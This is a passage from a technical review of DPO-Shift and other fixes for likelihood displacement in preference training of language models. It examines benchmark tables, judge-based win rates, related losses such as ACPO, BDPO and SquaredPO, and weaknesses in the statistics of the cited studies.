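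The only likelihood number that Yang and colleagues print for DPO-Shift is its perplexity on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback's test set, which was 4.475 at $f = 0.95$, compared with 18.996 for DPO. They count the lower perplexity as a further potential advantage. But perplexity is $e$ raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token, so a lower perplexity on chosen responses is the same thing as a higher likelihood, and it isn't separate evidence that the model's own answers are better.

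The difference is also surprisingly large. The perplexities correspond to average log-probabilities per token of −1.50 at $f = 0.95$ and −2.94 for DPO. If the same ratio held for the Qwen baseline, DPO-Shift would have ended at about −200, far above the −333 before training. A 5% change in one weight seems unlikely to cause such a large increase. The figures may come from Llama, since Yang and colleagues don't name the model they measured. A few very unlikely responses may also dominate DPO's average. The SFT model's perplexity would have answered the question directly, but they don't report it.

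### MT-Bench

The team used MT-Bench to test the models it had trained on UltraFeedback. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and a judge model, here GPT-4o, grades each answer from 1 to 10. The table leaves out four of the constant weights, none of which beat DPO on either model.

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| Constant 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
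| Constant 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| Constant 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| Constant 0.85 | 6.644 | 6.775 |
| Constant 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| Constant 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| Rising from 0.75 | 6.588 | 6.775 |
| Rising from 0.85 | 6.425 | 6.806 |
| Rising from 0.95 | 6.519 | 7.044 |
| Falling to 0.75 | 6.613 | 6.742 |
| Falling to 0.85 | 6.481 | 6.906 |
| Falling to 0.95 | 6.606 | 6.944 |

On Llama, 7 of the 16 DPO-Shift settings beat DPO, and the best used a constant value of 0.9. On Qwen, only three did, and all three varied the value during training. A constant 0.95 scored below DPO on Llama and tied with it on Qwen. Yang and colleagues describe these results as comparable to DPO's and sometimes superior, which is fair, though most settings did not beat DPO on either model.

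DPO-Shift's best settings beat DPO by 0.225 on Llama and 0.169 on Qwen. Those gains are small compared with the noise. Llama's score falls by 0.294 between constant weights of 0.9 and 0.95, and the method gives no reason to expect a dip there. DPO also had only one attempt while DPO-Shift had 16, so the best of the 16 would probably have scored higher than DPO even if the weight made no difference. The best constant weight on Llama, 0.9, scored 0.15 below DPO on Qwen.

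The results are clearer for low weights, since every constant weight of 0.75 or less did worse than DPO on both models, even though these weights made the chosen responses more likely than higher weights did. Only the two schedules that varied the weight between 0.95 and 1 beat DPO on both models, and the rising one beat it by just 0.006 on Llama. The team didn't test constant weights from 0.96 to 0.99 on MT-Bench, which would have been a natural check on these two schedules.

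### Win rates against DPO

Yang and colleagues considered MT-Bench a poor test of how well a model matches the chosen responses, so they designed a second test. A judge model, a compressed version of Llama 3.3-70B, receives a question, the dataset's reference answer, and one response each from DPO-Shift and DPO. It picks the response closer in meaning to the reference answer, while also weighing helpfulness, accuracy and detail. They instructed it to ignore length, accept correct alternatives on open-ended questions, and call a tie if the responses differ only in wording.

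The team again used the models trained on UltraFeedback, with 2,000 questions from UltraFeedback's test set and 2,000 from Capybara. The table shows the percentage of wins over DPO minus the percentage of losses:

| Model compared with DPO | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, Capybara | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, Capybara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | −46.6 | −21.7 | −49.5 | −55.4 |
| Constant 0.55 | −10.4 | +4.5 | −11.3 | −34.1 |
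| Constant 0.65 | −7.6 | +6.6 | −6.4 | −27.8 |
| Constant 0.75 | −6.5 | −18.1 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Constant 0.85 | −1.8 | −12.5 | +10.7 | +3.5 |
| Constant 0.95 | +12.7 | −1.8 | +13.9 | +8.6 |
| Falling to 0.95 | +9.5 | +12.9 | +9.6 | +9.5 |
| Rising from 0.95 | +12.6 | +10.7 | +16.8 | +8.6 |

The authors conclude that DPO-Shift consistently outperforms DPO when $f$ is relatively close to 1. At the three settings closest to 1, it beat DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was nearly a tie: with a constant $f$ of 0.95, Llama on Capybara won 30.75% of the time and lost 32.55%. Sampling error on 2,000 questions is about two points, so the choice of questions alone doesn't explain margins of nine or more, though differences between training runs could. Llama's results on Capybara are especially erratic, since 0.55 and 0.65 beat DPO while 0.75 and 0.85 clearly lost.

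The test's design also favours DPO-Shift, because the loss pushes the model harder towards the dataset's chosen answers and the judge rewards closeness to an answer from the dataset. Something else evidently affects the judge's verdicts too. If the likelihood of the chosen answers alone decided the outcome, the lowest weights should have done best, but they did badly on three of the four tests. The printed prompt also puts the DPO-Shift response first and the DPO response second, and the paper doesn't mention swapping them. Judge models often favour one position, which could account for part of a ten-point lead, although the SFT model lost heavily in the same position.

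Yang and colleagues say that models trained with DPO generally gave longer, less meaningful and lower-quality answers than models trained with DPO-Shift. They don't report answer lengths or blind human ratings, so this is only their impression.

### Missing comparisons

These experiments compare DPO-Shift only with DPO. Yang and colleagues say they left out other variants because earlier work found that many of them have no clear advantage over DPO, and because the sweep over $f$ had already used up their computing budget. The budget limit is understandable, but the first reason is weaker, because a variant can be no better than DPO on general benchmarks and still do more to prevent displacement.

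The team didn't compare DPO-Shift with adding an SFT term, which Razin and colleagues had already tried. That would have been the most useful comparison, because if the SFT term gave the same likelihood with the same loss of accuracy, there would be little reason to prefer DPO-Shift. The team also didn't compare their method with filtering out similar pairs. Filtering can leave alone the pairs on which DPO already works as intended, whereas a constant $f$ weakens the push against the rejected response on those pairs too.

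They also didn't test whether the models refuse harmful requests, which Razin and colleagues had tested. Neither MT-Bench nor the win-rate test measures refusals, so a model could do well on both even if training had made it less likely to refuse.

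## What later experiments and other remedies show

Yang and colleagues tested DPO-Shift on text models and compared it only with DPO. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with five other methods when training models that answer questions about images.

### A test on vision-language models

The group works at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and ran the experiment to promote its own method, ACPO. It took InternVL3-Instruct models with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, which had gone through SFT but not preference training, and trained each for one pass over about 320,000 preference pairs. The dataset is private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

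DPO-Shift should help when the chosen and rejected responses share text, as they do in some of these pairs. For image descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the SFT model wrote the rejected one, often under worse conditions. Sometimes the SFT model had to continue the opening of the chosen response, with or without the image, so both responses began with the same words. DPO-Shift at $f = 0.95$ keeps 5% of the push toward this shared opening, whereas DPO keeps none.

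Huang and colleagues set DPO-Shift's coefficient to 0.95 and report no other value. They describe the method as adding a fixed offset to keep the two rewards apart, but the coefficient is a multiplier. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction of "adding a parameter function" to the rejected reward, which may explain the confusion. An offset of 0.95 would hardly matter next to final margins of about 27, yet the curves for DPO and DPO-Shift differ clearly, so Huang and colleagues probably used the multiplier.

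Under DPO, the chosen reward rose at first, started to fall after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. With DPO-Shift, the chosen reward fell less and levelled off a little above +4, about half of ACPO's gain of 8.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of +2 means that a response's log-probability is 20 higher than under the reference model, so even DPO left chosen responses more likely, on average, than before training. The group uses "displacement" to mean the fall from the peak. The experiment can't show whether DPO-Shift would preserve the original likelihood when DPO pushes it below the starting point.

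DPO, DPO-Shift and ACPO all ended with margins of about 27, with ACPO slightly ahead. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) sensibly proposes that a remedy should raise the chosen likelihood while reducing the DPO loss about as much as DPO does. Judging by the average margin, DPO-Shift came close to meeting that standard here.

That doesn't refute the trade-off in Theorem 2.1. The theorem is about smoothed reward accuracy, which is already practically at its maximum for a pair with a margin of 27. DPO's push on such a pair is a few trillionths of its initial strength. Accuracy depends on the pairs with margins near zero, and Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy. A drop of a few percent in the margin would also be hard to see in a plot. The result suggests that a weight of 0.95 does little harm on this data, where many rejected responses are plainly wrong.

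The benchmark results depend on the size of the model. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, RealWorldQA asks about everyday scenes, and OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images. All scores are out of 100:

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | DPO | DPO-Shift | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 14B | 88.48 | 86.89 | 89.00 | 89.22 |
| POPE | 8B | 88.80 | 86.85 | 86.87 | 89.32 |
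| RealWorldQA | 14B | 69.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| RealWorldQA | 8B | 71.2 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| OCRBench v2, English | 14B | 45.6 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| OCRBench v2, English | 8B | 46.4 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 48.0 |

At 14B, DPO-Shift more than recovered what DPO lost on POPE and nearly matched ACPO. At 8B, however, the same weight made almost no difference on POPE, and DPO-Shift scored lower than DPO on RealWorldQA.

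Huang and colleagues also had Gemini compare ACPO's answers with those of every other method, and swapped the order of the answers to cancel out position bias. ACPO beat all of them, but Gemini did not compare DPO-Shift directly with DPO.

### Weights that adapt during training

ACPO is itself a version of DPO-Shift in which the weight depends on how far training has come. It sets a target for the margin that grows with the length of the two responses, and calculates the weight for each batch as

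$$\alpha = \frac{r^+ - \delta\,(|y^+|+|y^-|)}{r^-},$$

where $\delta = 0.1$. Take two responses of 100 tokens each, which gives a target of 20. If the chosen reward is 5 and the rejected reward is −25, the margin of 30 is above the target, and the weight is $(5-20)/(-25) = 0.6$. If the margin were below 20, the formula would give a weight above 1. The group limits the weight to between 0.3 and 0.95 and treats it as a constant when computing gradients.

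Until a batch reaches its target, ACPO therefore does the same as DPO-Shift at 0.95. After that, it relaxes the push against the rejected responses. This resembles the falling schedules that Yang and colleagues tried, except that the weight depends on the model's progress instead of the step number. The length-dependent target seems to matter as much as the adaptive weight. When the group replaced it with a fixed target, the 14B model's POPE score dropped to 88.51, below DPO-Shift's 89.00.

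Chen and colleagues' reward calibration method rescales both the chosen and rejected pushes. Its target is the middle of the disentanglement band, where the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight is $R^* = \|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$. If the loss has a ratio of $R$, which is 1 for DPO, the method multiplies the chosen push by $\sqrt{R^*/R}$ and divides the rejected push by the same number. In the earlier worked example, with gradient lengths of 1 and 1.25, the chosen push grows by 12% and the rejected push shrinks by 11%, which gives the same ratio as DPO-Shift at $f = 0.8$.

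Computing full gradients for every pair would be slow, so Chen and colleagues compute them only for the output layer or the last trainable layers. They also smooth the ratio with a running average over recent pairs, so in practice the method applies one slowly changing weight rather than a separate weight for each pair. On Pythia-2.8B, calibration raised DPO's average score on four benchmarks from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the smoothing. The heaviest smoothing, which averages over roughly a thousand updates, did about as well as the lightest. Tracking individual pairs may therefore matter less than finding a good overall weight, which is encouraging for DPO-Shift.

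DPO gained most on Mistral-7B, where calibration raised its average over six benchmarks by 12.18 points, from 24.26 to 36.44. The scores without calibration look wrong, however:

| Mistral-7B without calibration | MMLU-Pro | BBH | ARC | MUSR | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 41.53 | 2.93 | 37.60 |
| DDRO | 11.66 | 29.12 | 22.70 | 35.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SimPO | 30.28 | 44.65 | 60.92 | 41.80 | 2.80 | 37.68 |

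DDRO and SimPO are two other preference methods. The DDRO run had collapsed, since it solved no maths problems. DPO's first three scores are identical to DDRO's, while its other three are close to SimPO's. DPO's score of 22.70 on ARC, a multiple-choice test mostly with four options, is no better than guessing. A model that could only guess on ARC would probably not solve as many of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems as a working model, so an evaluation or copying error seems more likely. On the three benchmarks where DPO's scores look normal, calibration changed them by 0.14, −0.23 and 0.61 points.

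On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO's average rose by 0.48 points, which is less than the standard error on five of the six benchmarks. The best evidence that answers improved comes from Pythia-2.8B, where the calibrated DPO model won about 70% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended prompts. But Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B at 200 times the learning rate they used for Qwen, which may have made plain DPO unusually easy to beat. They didn't test DPO-Shift.

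### Other losses and other data

DPO-Shift weakens the push against the rejected response but lets it continue indefinitely. Bounded-DPO (BDPO), the method in *Rethinking DPO*, limits how much that push can achieve. In the DPO loss, it replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-|x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-|x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x).$$

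At $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can't drop below half of the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. So if the loss on a pair is below its starting value, the chosen response must still have at least half of its original probability. DPO-Shift has no such lower bound at any positive weight. The guarantee holds for a single pair whose loss never rises. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while some chosen responses drop below half of their original probability.

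BDPO did better than DPO on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. With Qwen2.5-7B, BDPO scored 74.28, compared with 73.53 for DPO with an SFT term and 72.73 for DPO. DPOP, which penalizes the model when a chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model, scored 72.46, slightly below DPO. Each setting had only one run, so differences this small could easily be noise.

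In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) examine the objective behind DPO. That objective rewards good responses and subtracts a penalty, the KL divergence, for moving away from the reference model. The penalty depends on each response's ratio $t$ of new to old probability through the function $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The DPO loss contains only responses from the dataset, and it can also be derived from a version of the objective that penalizes only those responses. Under a mild assumption, every optimum of that version gives each of these responses, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of its original probability.

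Their replacement, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In the loss, this amounts to dividing $\beta$ by $t$, so a response that has lost probability gets a larger coefficient. The group trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
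| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Chosen responses still became less likely with SquaredPO, but by much less than with DPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with only 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO protected the model from overtraining but barely improved on the starting model, and after one pass it had no advantage over DPO. Yang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both trained for a single pass, so they may not have tested DPO-Shift under the conditions where it would help most.

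Changing the rejected responses may do more than changing the loss. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the loss and the chosen responses fixed and varied only the model that wrote the rejected ones. They trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on code and maths. Wrong answers from smaller models worked better than the trained model's own mistakes, which are often near misses. For a 14B model, accuracy on coding problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of rejected responses from a 1B model increased from zero to 100%. This fits the advice of Razin and colleagues to use clearly different responses, and changing the source of the rejected responses doesn't require discarding most of the pairs. But similarity can't explain the whole effect, because even wrong answers taken from other prompts, with their code tokens shuffled, were more useful than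 gibberish of the same length.

### Whether higher likelihood means better answers

The most systematic comparison of DPO variants is Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 20 losses, including DPO, five times each, and tested the results on GSM8K. None of the others was significantly better than DPO. DPO-Shift wasn't among them, but several losses that protect or directly raise the chosen likelihood were:

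| Loss | How it supports the chosen response | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | includes an SFT term | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | penalizes a fall below the reference model | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| Cal-DPO | calibrates the implicit rewards | 52.2% | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | includes an SFT term | 51.4% | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| DPO | no added support | 49.8% | | |

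Because Li made 19 comparisons, each needed a p-value below 0.0026 to count as significant. This threshold guards against false positives, but with five runs per loss it also makes real gains easy to miss. Li estimates an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, but that can't be right, because a 3.9-point gain fell well short of the threshold. All four losses in the table did better than DPO on average, so the study is only weak evidence that protecting the chosen response is useless.

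Li's results also call for caution because Li used default settings for every loss and later found a bug that had made many runs ignore their random seeds. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, yet the results table shows accuracy varying for each of the 12. The ranking also changes with model size. In Li's separate comparison across sizes, SFT alone scored five points higher than DPO at 1.5B and seven points lower at 7B.

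*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) challenges DPO-Shift's aim more directly. Shi and colleagues trained 7B and 35B Command R models with DPO and two similar methods, using six settings for each, and tracked the chosen likelihood throughout. They used a reward model to compare the answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best answers usually came from models with a middling chosen likelihood, rather than the highest likelihood or the largest margin. A slightly lower likelihood went with more varied output, which Shi and colleagues think helps with unfamiliar prompts, but recall of facts on two question-answering tests was better at higher likelihood.

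These are correlations, and a lower chosen likelihood may only reflect longer training, since answers improve early in DPO training while that likelihood falls. Still, the pattern fits the MT-Bench results for DPO-Shift, where the lowest weights made chosen responses most likely but led to worse answers than DPO.

Shi and colleagues also suggest how to tell when the likelihood has fallen too far. At first, the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens become more even as the model spreads probability across more alternatives. If they start to become less even again while the chosen likelihood is still falling, other tokens have become more likely than those in the chosen response. Under DPO, answers often started to get worse at about that point. A second warning sign is a drop in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes output more random. Developers could monitor both signs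 during training and stop early.

Keeping the chosen likelihood steady doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) describes a 4B model trained with DPO and an SFT term. Its chosen reward stayed almost flat, and over 96% of the margin came from pushing down rejected responses. In eight runs, the model's accuracy at extracting fields from financial filings hardly changed, but its accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task absent from the preference data, fell by 30 points. The correct labels became less likely, so protecting the chosen responses in the training data didn't protect correct answers to other prompts. The study included no run without the SFT term, so the damage might have been worse without it.

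Where the lost probability goes matters most. An open-ended question has many good answers, and one of them can become less likely without much harm. *ComPO* (2025) points out that maths and reasoning problems have few correct responses, so displacement is more likely to hurt there. Li's averages on GSM8K fit that view, although a correct solution can still be worded in many ways. The strongest evidence against the claim that displacement is harmless comes from Razin and colleagues, who trained models to refuse and got fewer refusals. None of the later comparisons of loss functions described here measured refusals, so they don't show whether the newer methods would prevent that failure.
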